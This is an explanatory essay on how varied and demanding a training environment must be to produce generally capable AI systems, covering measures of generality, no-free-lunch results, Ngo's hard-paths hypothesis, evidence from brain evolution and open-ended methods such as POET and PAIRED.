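# How rich must a training environment be to select for general capabilities?

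## What is meant by a rich environment and a general system

A machine learning system acquires its abilities from a training environment, which may be a data set it learns to predict or a real or simulated setting in which it acts and receives a score. General capabilities are abilities that let a system do, or quickly learn, many tasks unlike the ones in its training. Some environments produce these, while others produce only a single skill, such as playing one board game well. An environment's richness is how varied and demanding it is. Researchers disagree about how rich an environment must be to produce general capabilities.

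Some think that only a few unusual environments would select for general capabilities. Others think a system needs an endless supply of new tasks, and still others that broad data, large models and enough computing power suffice. The dispute matters in practice because, if narrow training reliably produced narrow systems, developers could keep an AI system from becoming dangerously capable by restricting what it learns from. One AI safety proposal depends on this reasoning.

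### Training as selection

A neural network's behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a program called an optimiser runs the network on some tasks, measures how well it did, and shifts each weight a little in the direction that would have improved the result. The optimiser works to reduce loss, a measure of error, when the network is trained to predict, and to increase reward when it is trained to act. After many of these steps, the network contains whatever computations helped on the training tasks.

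Performance on other tasks does not enter into it. Write $T$ for a task, $p(T)$ for the probability that training presents it, and $S(\theta,T)$ for the average score on that task of a network with weights $\theta$. The optimiser works to raise

$$J(\theta)=\sum_T p(T)\,S(\theta,T).$$

The tasks and their probabilities make up the task distribution. A task outside it has $p(T)=0$, so being good at that task does not raise a network's $J$. A network can therefore become competent at such a task only as a by-product, when a computation that improves performance on the training tasks also happens to work on it.

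*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a post on the Alignment Forum, explains the mechanism using the example of picking up trash. If a circuit in the network makes grabbing more likely when trash is near, and grabbing trash earns reward, training strengthens the circuit. Training strengthens a heuristic in every context where it helps, so one that helps in many contexts gains more overall than one that helps in a single context. Variety in training should therefore favour general heuristics. But the post allows that training may contain so few kinds of reward that a patchwork of special-purpose rules, one for each kind, performs as well as any alternative could. The post is about motivation, and its argument extends to abilities through a comparison with language models, which learn general patterns of text as well as particular passages.

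Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, argued in a conversation with Daniel Filan (*First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*) that a system can get by on memorised heuristics in a narrow domain, but needs a more efficient approach if it faces a wide range of environments, a long time horizon or a shortage of data. On this account, an environment selects for generality when generality raises the score and nothing easier to learn raises it as much.

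In pretraining, usually the first of two stages of training, a language model learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains why this single task can teach a model so much. To continue a worked solution to 347 × 28, a model needs the procedure for multiplying multi-digit numbers. To continue the records of varied chess games, it needs the rules of chess. To continue a story about two ex-colleagues who want the same job, it needs some model of what each of them believes and wants.

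Later stages often use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the system acts, receives reward, and changes so that higher-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) defines an environment by its possible states, the actions open to the agent, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, the reward, and the partial observations from which the agent must infer the current state. The agent's policy assigns a probability to each action given the history so far. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected value of $\sum_k \gamma^k r_{t+k}$, the sum of future rewards $r$, in which a factor $\gamma$ below 1 gives later rewards less weight. An RL agent's actions change what it sees next, unlike a model's predictions during pretraining, which have no effect on the text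 in the corpus.

Transfer is the effect that training on one task has on performance at another. Claims about it are easy to misread because "new" can describe two different tests. A held-out case is a fresh example of a task the system already practises, such as a photograph of a cat that was missing from the training set. An unfamiliar task has different rules or a different goal. François Chollet, then at Google, made this distinction in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He calls success on held-out cases local generalization, and he includes success on newly generated video game levels, since the levels come from a known distribution. Broad generalization covers a whole category of situations that the system's makers did not foresee, and his example is a robot that can enter any kitchen and make a cup of coffee. Extreme generalization extends to tasks that share only abstract features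 with anything the system has met before. Chollet judged at the time that deep learning had reached only local generalization. That judgment is now dated, since Li and colleagues credit leading models of 2026 with complex tool use and long-horizon planning, but new levels of a familiar game still test only local generalization.

### Two measures of generality

How general is a system that can do many things? The most ambitious answer comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, who distilled the definitions of psychologists and AI researchers into one phrase, the ability to achieve goals "in a wide range of environments", and then turned the phrase into a formula:

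$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, any rule that picks the next action from the history of observations, rewards and earlier actions. $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward is at most 1, and $\mu$ is one of them. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected total reward in $\mu$. Each environment's rewards define success there, so goals have no separate symbol. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Every extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one that takes 20 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 30. Infinitely many environments cannot all count equally, and under this weighting agents score higher, on average, if they use Occam's razor, the habit of preferring the simplest hypothesis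 that fits.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, scores very low on this measure because it gets a high reward in one environment of small weight and almost none elsewhere. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations, since that learner can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment.

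$\Upsilon$ is not computable because $K$ is not computable in general. The ranking of two agents can also change with the reference machine, which is in effect the programming language used to measure program length. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) therefore treats the formula as a theoretical definition that is unsuitable for testing real agents directly. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) points out that one can also restrict $E$ to a smaller set of environments. Any benchmark with many tasks does something similar.

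Chollet objects that a tally of achievements leaves out how the system came by them. He measures the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. Stripped of notation, each task contributes the expected value of

$$\frac{\text{skill}\times\text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors}+\text{experience}},$$

and the measure averages these contributions over a chosen scope of tasks, with more weight on tasks that the evaluator values more. Priors are what the system already holds about the solution before training starts. Experience is the relevant new information it receives during training. Generalization difficulty needs more explanation. Take the shortest program that performs perfectly in training and ask how much one must add to it to get a program that passes the test, as a share of the latter's length. If the training solution already passes, the difficulty is zero, and the task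 adds nothing to the system's intelligence however high the score.

The denominator is there because practice can increase skill without improving generalisation. Chollet describes a lookup table that stores situations with the right response to each, and responds to a new situation with the response stored for the most similar old one. Given unlimited samples of a video game, the table will play it arbitrarily well. But it will generalise no better than before, because its ability to generalise depends on the similarity rule, which was fixed before the first entry was added. His real-world example is OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players, though only in a version with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of its public release, players well below champion level had found reliable ways to beat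 it.

The two measures can give the same machine very different scores. A system that starts with enormous knowledge may score high on Legg and Hutter's measure, which counts the reward the system collects, regardless of what it took to acquire that knowledge. (Slow learning does lower an agent's score, because the agent misses out on reward in the meantime.) Chollet would divide by that knowledge. He also rejects a single absolute scale, because he sees human intelligence as specialised too. He thinks a measure has to start from a stated scope, and proposes the tasks that matter to humans. Somebody worried about what an AI system could do in the world has reason to care more about the reward it can collect, wherever the ability came from. Chollet's measure is better for finding out whether training produced an ability to learn or merely wide coverage. People who speak of general capabilities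 tend to mean some mix of what a system can do and how well it can learn.

### What the no-free-lunch theorems imply

The no-free-lunch results, best known from the 1990s, may seem to rule out general learners. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives a short version. If every possible way of assigning labels to a set of items is equally likely, and a learner sees the correct labels for some of the items, its error rate on the rest, averaged over all assignments, is $(|Y|-1)/|Y|$, where $|Y|$ is the number of labels. With two labels that is 50%, the same as guessing at random. This holds for every learner, because when all assignments are equally likely, the labels already seen carry no information about the others. Lattimore and Hutter remark that, on the same assumption, a thousand years of blue skies would leave green as likely as blue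 for tomorrow.

A learner must favour some patterns over others before it sees any data, but this does not mean that each domain needs its own learner, because real problems are not drawn uniformly from all possible problems. Almost all problems drawn that way would be noise that cannot be compressed. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) showed that real data sets compress well and that neural networks lean towards simple patterns even in domains far from those they were designed for. They reshaped tables of data on clicks and airline delays into images and found that computer vision networks fitted the correct labels more readily than random ones. The language model GPT-3 favoured simpler number sequences, and so did untrained networks of the same type, so at least part of the preference is present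 before training.

Even a learner that prefers simple rules can generalize badly from a narrow sample. Lattimore and Hutter take the sixteen strings of four binary digits, from 0000 to 1111, and label each with its first digit. Their learner always adopts the simplest rule that fits what it has seen. Trained on the first eight strings, which all begin with 0, it will probably adopt the rule "always answer 0" and get every remaining string wrong. If coin tosses decide which strings it trains on, the same learner will very likely find the right rule. Only experiments can determine how widely the samples must spread when the tasks are chess, code or conversation, since the no-free-lunch theorems don't specify this.

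### The parts of richness

There is no standard unit for measuring this spread. Li and colleagues surveyed the environments that developers build for language-model agents. They found established methods for checking that an environment works correctly, but little research on how to measure its diversity, complexity or fidelity to the real world. Someone who calls one environment richer than another may mean any of five properties.

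The number of tasks is the easiest to raise, because a program with random inputs can produce endless levels or puzzles, a technique called procedural generation. Structural difference, the extent to which the tasks call for different solutions, is harder to increase. Legg and Hutter separate difficulty from complexity with the example of an intricate environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Such an environment takes a long program to describe but no skill to master. A task is difficult when even its simplest good solution is complex, and its difficulty depends partly on the horizon, which is how far ahead the agent must plan. Looking five steps ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. Observational detail is the amount of information the agent receives at each step, much of which may be irrelevant. An environment may also contain other agents, and if they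 learn too, the task gets harder as the agent being trained improves.

| | Chess | Maze generator | Web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | One game | Billions of mazes | Very many |
| Structural difference | None | Slight | Large |
| Difficulty and horizon | High, over dozens of moves | Modest, rising with size | From trivial to expert, with a score for each word |
| Observational detail | 64 squares, all visible | Low on a map, higher from inside | Symbols only |
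| Other agents | One opponent | None | Many on the page, none who respond |

A large number of mazes doesn't necessarily make a training environment rich. With a 32-bit random input, the maze generator can produce more than four billion mazes, but if none of them contains a loop, a learner can get out of every one by keeping one hand on the wall. Once it has learned to do this, training on a million more would give it no reason to learn anything else.

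A difficult task does not require general abilities if a shortcut can solve it. Human chess players draw on planning, memory and study, and in the 1970s many researchers supposed that a machine would need the same general abilities to play well. Deep Blue played well using search and hand-built knowledge of the game. Chollet comments that general abilities make chess solvable, but "there is no clear path from the specific to the general".

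Web text contains many structurally different tasks, which chess and mazes do not, but it is fixed. Li and colleagues point out that a fixed data set cannot adjust as the model improves. Material far above the model's level can make training unstable, and material it has already mastered adds nothing. A pretraining corpus may also contain thousands of arguments, but nobody in them responds to the model.

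## The view that few environments produce general intelligence

An environment can reward general ability and still fail to produce it. Richard Ngo discusses this possibility in a 2020 post, *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development*. Ngo loosely defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that performs about as well as humans on a wide range of tasks. Even if some setting of a network's weights would make it generally intelligent, he suspects that few environments would lead training to that setting.

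### Why training may miss the best solution

The answer depends on how far general systems outscore narrow ones in an environment, and on whether training can reach a general system by small steps. Ngo pictures both on a loss landscape, a terrain in which each point is one setting of the weights and the height of the ground is the loss at that setting. Training starts somewhere on the terrain and keeps stepping downhill. Let $G$ be the settings that make the network generally intelligent and $L(\theta)$ the loss with weights $\theta$. The advantage of general systems over narrow ones is then

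$$A=\min_{\theta\notin G}L(\theta)-\min_{\theta\in G}L(\theta).$$

If $A$ is positive, the lowest point on the terrain is a general system. But $A$ does not measure the slopes between that point and where training starts. Training moves downhill, so it may end at a local minimum, a point from which every small step leads up, and the system there may be narrow.

An environment might contain a thousand puzzles that can all be solved by one general method. A network could instead learn a separate rule for each puzzle, and each rule would lower the loss a little as soon as the network learned it. If the parts of the general method lower the loss only once they all work together, the network will learn the rules first. By the time it has a rule for nearly every puzzle, the general method can hardly lower the loss any further.

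What Ngo calls the easy paths hypothesis is that in many environments, general systems far outperform narrow ones and training has a favourable route to general systems. The hard paths hypothesis is that such environments are rare, even among those that combine many separate tasks. If the hard paths hypothesis is true, most models will develop only narrow skills unless their environment has particular features. Ngo suggests these might include competition among many agents, realistic simulation and certain kinds of human feedback.

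Both hypotheses also depend on the optimiser and the model. A perfect optimiser would go straight to the lowest point of the loss landscape, however rough it was. Ngo assumes that the optimiser is much like today's and that the models have few built-in assumptions, so the environment determines most of what they learn.

### The case for hard paths

Ngo's main argument comes from the history of AI. Researchers expected chess, Go and the strategy game StarCraft to demand general intelligence, but each time they ended up with a system that was good only at that game. Ngo concludes that anyone who now proposes a set of tasks that would require general intelligence should explain why they are better placed to judge this than those researchers were. However, the examples are all single games with fixed rules, so they are weak evidence about environments that are varied as well as difficult.

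Ngo also points out that training doesn't reward performance on tasks outside the task distribution. Developers can add more tasks, but never anything near the full range they would want an AGI to handle. Humans somehow became able to do tasks that evolution never selected them for, such as mathematics.

Developers can counter memorisation with regularisation, a family of techniques, such as penalising large weights, that discourage a network from fitting its training data too closely. Ngo expected regularisation to help, but thought little was understood about how far it could turn an environment that yields narrow systems into one that yields general ones. Ngo also raised the possibility that DNA's limited storage had a similar effect in evolution, pushing animals out of narrow solutions.

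Humans look like a counterexample to hard paths, because nobody designed our ancestors' environment to make them intelligent. Ngo's reply is that we would find a successful environment in our past whether such environments were common or rare, since only beings with general intelligence can ask the question. Write $E$ for easy paths, $H$ for hard paths, and $O$ for the observation that our own environment was sufficient. If the universe contains at least one success under either hypothesis, then

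$$\frac{P(O\mid E,\ \text{somebody observes})}{P(O\mid H,\ \text{somebody observes})}=1,$$

and an observation that is equally probable under both hypotheses supports neither. Our existence proves that a suitable environment is possible but gives no indication of how likely one is. The argument takes the existence of observers as given. Some philosophers prefer a rule that gives more weight to hypotheses on which more observers exist, and that rule would favour easy paths.

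Ngo therefore imagines giving another animal species as many neurons as a human has, with no increase in size, weight or energy use. Its body stays as it is now, and only the structure and content of its brain evolve, for about a hundred million years and without human contact. If easy paths to general intelligence are common, many species should become able to do advanced mathematics or work out scientific laws. Ngo expects that most would only get better at what they already do. Many are too solitary for communication to matter much, and many lack the limbs for complex tools. Others might soon exploit their neighbours so well that further intelligence would add little.

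Nobody can run this experiment, so its result is a guess, and the observer problem affects that guess too. Chimpanzees share most of our evolutionary history, so their success would tell us little that our own doesn't. Even distant species may share some old ingredient, such as sexual selection, that AI training would lack. When a commenter summed up the argument as "elephants didn't evolve intelligence", the reply was that this fact is nearly worthless as evidence, because if elephants had evolved it, they would be the ones wondering about primates. The argument needs the stronger claim that elephants *wouldn't* have evolved intelligence even with more time and neurons that used no energy.

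### Objections and replies

AI developers can design environments on purpose, which evolution could not. One commenter on Ngo's post added that evolution faced chicken-and-egg problems that AI does not. Language is useful to a speaker only if others can understand it, and the abilities needed for a technological society bring little benefit before one exists. An AI trained on human text gets the language ready-made. Ngo accepted the point and edited the post, but expected other ingredients to be harder to supply. Even the best video games of 2020 let an agent handle objects far less freely than hands do. And a model might need thousands or millions of example theories before it learned to reason scientifically instead of repeating known science.

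Another commenter denied that environments were holding the field back, arguing that a lack of simulators had not limited progress on Go, nor a shortage of games progress on Atari, and that GPT-3 had not gone through all its available text even once. Ngo conceded that environments were probably not the bottleneck then, but thought that progress on existing environments was poor evidence about the coming decades. Ngo asked whether researchers with 10,000 times the computing power and algorithms ten years ahead would know what to train on to get much closer to AGI. One option Ngo suggested was to mark which passages in GPT-3's training text contained good reasoning.

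A longer exchange concerned network architecture. One commenter said that transformers, the type of network behind GPT-3, could not reason, and that a better architecture trained on the same text would become an AGI. Ngo thought that a network learns to reason if its task requires it. If GPT-3 handled language well without reasoning, then predicting text perhaps did not require reasoning, just as chess had not. Rohin Shah, who summarised the post for the *Alignment Newsletter*, broadly agreed, but pointed out that nobody yet knew whether larger transformers would reason.

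GPT-3 shifted opinion. Shah had counted hard paths among the main reasons for expecting AGI later than other researchers did, but now gave more weight to the idea that designing the environment "won't be too hard". Ngo agreed that GPT-3 was evidence that the environment mattered less than it had seemed. Ngo, who had worked at DeepMind in the years before, later recalled on the podcast Manifold how little language work went on there. The leadership believed that intelligence needed "grounded, embodied data", and the lab focused on agents that moved around simulated worlds. In the 2022 conversation with Filan, Ngo cited GPT-3's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt as perhaps the best illustration so far of how scale alone can widen what a system does. By then, Ngo also doubted that reasoning would require a new architecture.

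### How the view stands in late 2026

Ngo thought it plausible in 2020 that training on language alone would level off before it produced reasoning. That worry now looks mostly wrong, and the commenter who thought transformers incapable of reasoning was wrong too. Models first trained to predict text now write software, work for long stretches as agents and prove new theorems.

But after training these models to predict text, developers also trained them with reinforcement learning in purpose-built environments, many of which reward reasoning that ends in a correct answer. This is similar to Ngo's suggestion of marking good reasoning in the training text. The size of the gain from even better environments is disputed. Redwood Research's *trust me bro just one more rl scale* (2025) mostly dismissed the argument that they would push progress above its existing trend.

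One success also doesn't show that suitable environments are common. Text is an unusual environment, because people wrote it while applying their general intelligence to almost everything they do. Systems that train only on Go are still narrow, however well they play. Even *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay that argues for simple networks and more computing power, says that networks learn properly only when the problems are "hard & rich enough". The evidence is therefore consistent with suitable environments being rare and one of them happening to be available on the internet. For somebody who hopes to keep AI systems narrow, the rarity of these environments matters more than the luck of having found one. AI history is also better evidence than human evolution in one respect, because researchers can see the environments that failed.

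### Evidence from the evolution of brains

Ngo allowed that human evolution might support easy paths if a careful look at our ancestral environment turned up no special ingredients. But Ngo listed many possible ingredients: large groups, cooked meat, coordinated hunting, sexual selection, extended childhood, teaching, the detection of norm violations, nimble fingers, a versatile voice and sharp senses. If all of them were needed together, a designer would have trouble reproducing them.

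The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed a more general answer in the 1990s, the environmental complexity thesis, which holds that the function of cognition is to help an organism deal with a complex environment. "Complex" here means varied. The variation has to affect how the organism should act, and the organism has to be able to observe something that reliably correlates with it. Billions of different mazes would not qualify if the same wall-following rule solved all of them.

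Biologists have tried to find out which kind of complexity selects for intelligence, using brain size as a proxy. Some propose that larger brains evolved to meet the demands of finding and processing food (ecological hypotheses), and others that they evolved to meet the demands of living among others who cooperate, compete and deceive (social hypotheses). Biologists usually test these hypotheses by comparing many species, correcting for body size and shared ancestry, and looking for the factors that correlate with larger brains.

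In the 1990s the evidence seemed to favour social life as the explanation for primate brain size. DeCasien's *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size* describes early plots in which primates living in larger groups had a larger neocortex relative to the rest of the brain, while the share of fruit in the diet was unrelated to neocortex size. *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality* (DeCasien, Williams and Higham, 2017) reversed this result with a much larger sample of primates and more recent family trees. Fruit eaters had larger brains than leaf eaters, and several measures of sociality did not predict brain size once diet was included in the analysis.

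Later studies have mostly supported the role of foraging. *Why big brains?* (Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara, 2021) found that diet was a consistent factor in brain size among primates, and that home range size was a prominent factor among carnivores. *Sociality, ecology and developmental constraints predict variation in brain size across birds* (Hardie and Cooney, 2022) covered 1,886 species and found that the way a species forages had a strong effect on brain size. Social bonds and territoriality also had effects, but not in the direction the social hypothesis predicts.

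There is still some evidence that social life favors larger brains in primates. *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* (2022) found that relative brain size falls when a lineage switches from fruit to leaves and rises when it moves to a more complex social system. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions* (2024) tested eleven variables. The distance a species travels each day, a proxy for how hard it is to find food, had a clear positive effect on the size of the whole brain and of both prefrontal regions. Population density, a proxy for social complexity, had a weaker effect except in the region at the very front of the brain, where its effect was as strong as that of distance.

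Some of the disagreement comes from the studies' methods. *Whatever you want* (2019) notes that most earlier studies used one of two data sets, one based on the weight of fresh brain parts and the other on the volume inside the skull. It systematically varied the data set and the list of candidate causes, and concluded that inconsistent results "are the rule, not the exception". A correlation between brain size and group size also doesn't show which causes the other, since brains that grew for some other reason might let animals live in larger groups.

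*Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution* (González-Forero and Gardner, 2018) uses a mathematical model to look for causes. Each female in the model divides her energy among her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. Her brain uses part of its share to learn and remember skills, which bring in more energy. She faces four kinds of challenge, in which she acts alone against nature, with a partner against nature, alone against another individual, or with a partner against another pair. The brain's energy requirements are based on measurements. The way females divide their energy over a lifetime then evolves, and the model gives the resulting brain and body masses in kilograms.

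One study searched through possible mixtures of challenges for one that would produce the brain and body size of a modern woman, about 1.3 kg and 50 kg. In the best fit, she faced nature alone 60% of the time, cooperated with others against nature 30% of the time, and competed as part of a group 10% of the time. Competition between individuals played practically no part.

More cooperation led to smaller brains, because an individual could rely on her partner's skills and put less energy into her own. Frequent competition led to brains too large for the body, or to a collapse in which growing a brain was no longer worthwhile. McElreath (2018), in *Sizing up human brain evolution*, explains why competition differs from foraging. Rivals also become more skilled, so extra skill may bring in little extra energy, whereas ecological challenges do not evolve to become harder in response.

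These percentages are fitted values, not observations of how early humans spent their time. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025), in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, list 26 parameters in a later version of the model. Twelve come from data, and the three that set the mixture of challenges were given the values that best reproduce adult brain and body sizes. When the two researchers compared the model's course of evolution with fossils, the path to *Homo sapiens* fit fairly well, but Neanderthals reached their full brain size too early, and the brain of *Homo habilis* swung implausibly between 400 grams and almost a kilogram.

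The later version contains a distinction close to Ngo's between the best solution and a reachable one. González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, followed the population step by step instead of computing only the end point. The same environment led to different results from different starting points. Under the conditions that produce modern humans, ancestors with large bodies evolve human-sized brains, while in ancestors with small bodies the brain may shrink away.

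Brain size in this model is also a by-product of selection on fertility. Brains get larger because development links brain size to fertility when food is hard to get and learning continues to bring benefits. The result depends on strong simplifications, including the assumption that survival is equally likely at every age, so greater intelligence does not help an animal live longer.

Much of this does not carry over to AI. In the model, cooperation shrinks brains because brain tissue uses a lot of energy, and competition fails to enlarge them because energy runs short. An AI developer chooses a network's size in advance and pays for its electricity. Ngo's thought experiment also removes the energy constraint, to explore what a large brain would then learn. Studies of brain size examine when a large brain's benefits justify the energy it uses, and they do not measure how general its abilities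 are.

The finding about the returns to learning may be more relevant. In González-Forero and Gardner's model, human-sized brains evolve only if additional skill keeps bringing in substantially more energy. They suggest that culture made this possible, because a young person who can learn from the accumulated skills of a whole population does not soon run out of useful things to learn. The model does not include culture, so McElreath calls the connection speculative. However, *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) models learning directly and also argues that culture drove the expansion of the brain. If this is right, the most unusual feature of our ancestors' environment was the culture they built up over a very long time, a large part of which is available to a language model from the start of training.

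## The view that an endless supply of new tasks is needed

A machine learning system in a fixed training environment usually runs out of things to learn. Researchers who study open-endedness see this as a central obstacle to more capable AI. A process is open-ended if it keeps producing things that are both new to an observer and learnable by that observer. The idea comes from artificial life, a field that tries to reproduce in software the way evolution keeps producing new kinds of organisms. For AI, this suggests that an algorithm should keep producing new tasks for as long as training lasts.

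### Why learning on fixed tasks stops

The premise of this view is that an algorithm gains nothing from running longer once it has solved its task (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020, *Enhanced POET*). A reinforcement learning system improves by comparing attempts that went well with attempts that went badly, so if every attempt succeeds, it has nothing to compare. A thousand tasks take longer to solve than one, but once the system has solved them all, somebody has to supply more.

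People may also be poor at choosing those tasks, because the steps that lead to a distant ability often don't resemble it. Wang and colleagues point out that microwave ovens came from people working on radar, not from people trying to heat food faster. They take evolution as their model because it produced both the problems, such as leaves high in trees, and the solutions, such as giraffes. However, Ngo's argument about observers implies that our existence does not show that such a process often succeeds.

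Hughes, Dennis and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) extend the argument to language models in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. They argue that a superhuman intelligence would by definition do a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match, so it would have to keep making discoveries that people could not predict. A model trained on a fixed data set can't do this forever, because an observer who had learned the same data would eventually stop being surprised. They conclude that a system has to gather new evidence by acting, testing and revising, much as scientists do.

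Hughes and colleagues make two concessions that weaken the claim. First, a sufficient data set is possible in principle, because any future superintelligence will have learned from some finite amount of data. They doubt only that anyone could efficiently collect it in advance, since people seldom record in full how they made their discoveries. Second, fixed training data does not strictly prevent a language model from combining ideas in new ways, because its output also depends on its prompt. Their argument is also limited to superhuman intelligence. They accept that models trained on internet data were already general in 2024, so they do not claim that general capabilities require an endless supply of tasks.

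They also predicted that gains from passive data and scale alone would soon level off. This is hard to judge because developers added reinforcement learning on purpose-built tasks. The resulting models have since proved new theorems, and both camps can cite that success as support for their view.

### A formal definition

Hughes and colleagues define open-endedness in terms of prediction. A system produces a sequence of artifacts $X_1, X_2, \ldots$, which might be designs, scientific papers or successive versions of an agent. An observer who has seen the first $t$ of them tries to predict a later one, $X_T$, and $\ell(t,T)$ is the observer's loss. The system is novel if, whatever the observer has seen so far, something less predictable always lies further ahead:

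$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')]>\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

It is learnable if seeing more of the sequence always improves the prediction of what comes later:

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)]<\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

An open-ended system satisfies both conditions, novelty and learnability. For example, an observer who has seen $t$ artifacts might have an expected loss of $T-t$ on artifact $T$. After two artifacts, the observer's loss is 3 on the fifth and 6 on the eighth, so novelty holds. After four, the loss on the fifth falls to 1, so learnability holds too.

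Random noise fails the test. A television showing uniform noise is learnable at first, while the observer works out the distribution, but after that every future frame is equally unpredictable, so the noise is no longer novel. Occasionally switching the television to an arbitrary new distribution restores novelty but removes learnability, because the old channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

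A game that somebody has completely worked out fails to be open-ended for a different reason. Suppose the artifacts are successive versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which improved by playing against itself. AlphaGo was open-ended for professional players because they kept meeting unexpected moves and could learn from them. An oracle who knew the optimal strategy and predicted only how each version would fare against it would never be surprised. An average player has the opposite problem, because the later versions play too strangely to learn from.

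AlphaGo also shows that an open-ended process can produce a narrow system. Even within Go, a process can meet the definition without exploring everything. Other researchers found strategies that beat reimplementations of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, and are simple enough for amateurs to learn. An endless stream of new tasks can therefore lead to general capabilities only if it draws on a broad space. Researchers have focused mostly on three ways to produce such a stream: evolving the tasks, designing them around the agent's weaknesses, and letting agents compete.

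### Obstacle courses that evolve with their walkers

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, evolved obstacle courses together with the agents that cross them. Each agent is a small neural network that controls the hips and knees of a simulated two-legged walker. The courses contain stumps, gaps, stairs and rough ground. The walker earns points for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls. It solves a course by reaching the end with at least 230 points.

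A run starts with one flat course and one untrained walker, and then repeats three steps.

1. POET makes new courses by randomly changing existing ones whose walkers already score 200 or more. Each new course inherits a walker. If that walker scores below 50 or above 300, POET discards the course as too hard or too easy. It gives priority to courses that differ most from earlier ones.
2. It trains every walker on its own course.
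3. It tries walkers on each other's courses. When a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor takes the resident's place.

The same training method did not solve the hard courses on its own. Wang and colleagues used it to train new walkers from scratch on three courses that POET had created and solved, with five runs per course. The best scores were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. The walkers got stuck in a local minimum where they stopped in front of the first serious obstacle, because falling loses 100 points and standing still loses none.

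Wang and colleagues built a curriculum that began on flat ground and raised the obstacles step by step towards a target course. Given as much computation as POET used, agents trained this way often solved the least difficult of POET's courses but fell well short on the harder ones.

The third step seems to explain much of the difference. In one run, a walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle along on its knees. Its copy on a course with small stumps kept stumbling, and eventually learned to stand up and jump. POET then moved this upright walker back to the flat course, where it scored 349, compared with 309 for the kneeling walker after the same amount of training. Around half of all attempts to replace a course's walker with one from another course succeeded. When Wang and colleagues switched transfers off, POET solved none of the courses in the hardest class.

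This is good evidence for one part of the open-endedness case, that a varied set of tasks can lead to a solution that direct training misses. Ngo's concern about the loss landscape was that direct training can miss solutions in this way. But the result provides little evidence about generality, because each walker specializes in its own kind of terrain.

POET's courses had a handful of adjustable features, such as stump height and gap width. After about 20,000 rounds, it too had almost stopped producing new courses that were neither too easy nor too hard and that it could eventually solve. For the 2020 version, Wang and colleagues let a second evolving network draw the ground, which in theory allowed any landscape. This version was still finding new courses after 60,000 rounds, though somewhat more slowly towards the end. The researchers still expected it to stop eventually, because a world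 of obstacle courses contains a limited range of things a walker can physically cross.

The 2020 version also had to recognise new kinds of course without a list of features. It ranks all the walkers by how well they do on each course, and treats two courses as different if the rankings differ. A walker that holds one leg in the air wastes energy and comes last on flat ground, but it may come first among high stumps. This is a rare attempt to measure structural difference directly, and it would count a million mazes that one rule can solve as nearly one maze.

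### Designing tasks by regret

In POET, people must set the limits for what is too easy and too hard by hand. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020), Dennis, Jaques and colleagues looked for a rule that would find the right difficulty automatically. In their approach, a developer specifies only what can vary, such as the positions of the walls in a maze, and an algorithm chooses the settings.

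Two simple ways of choosing work badly. Random settings scatter blocks about the maze and rarely form corridors. An adversary that tries to make the agent fail soon learns to wall off the goal, and nobody can learn from a maze without a solution. Dennis and colleagues therefore trained three networks together: a designer that builds mazes, a protagonist, which is the agent they want to train, and an antagonist, a second agent that attempts the same mazes. The designer's reward is the protagonist's regret, the amount by which the antagonist outscores it:

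$$\text{Regret}(\theta)=U^{\theta}(\pi^{A})-U^{\theta}(\pi^{P}).$$

Here $\theta$ is the maze, and $U^{\theta}(\pi^{A})$ and $U^{\theta}(\pi^{P})$ are the total rewards that the antagonist and the protagonist collect in it. The method is called PAIRED. Suppose scores range from 0 to 1, with extra reward for reaching the goal quickly. Four mazes might then compare as follows, using invented scores.

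| Maze | Antagonist | Protagonist | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Short corridor with two turns | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Long winding maze | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

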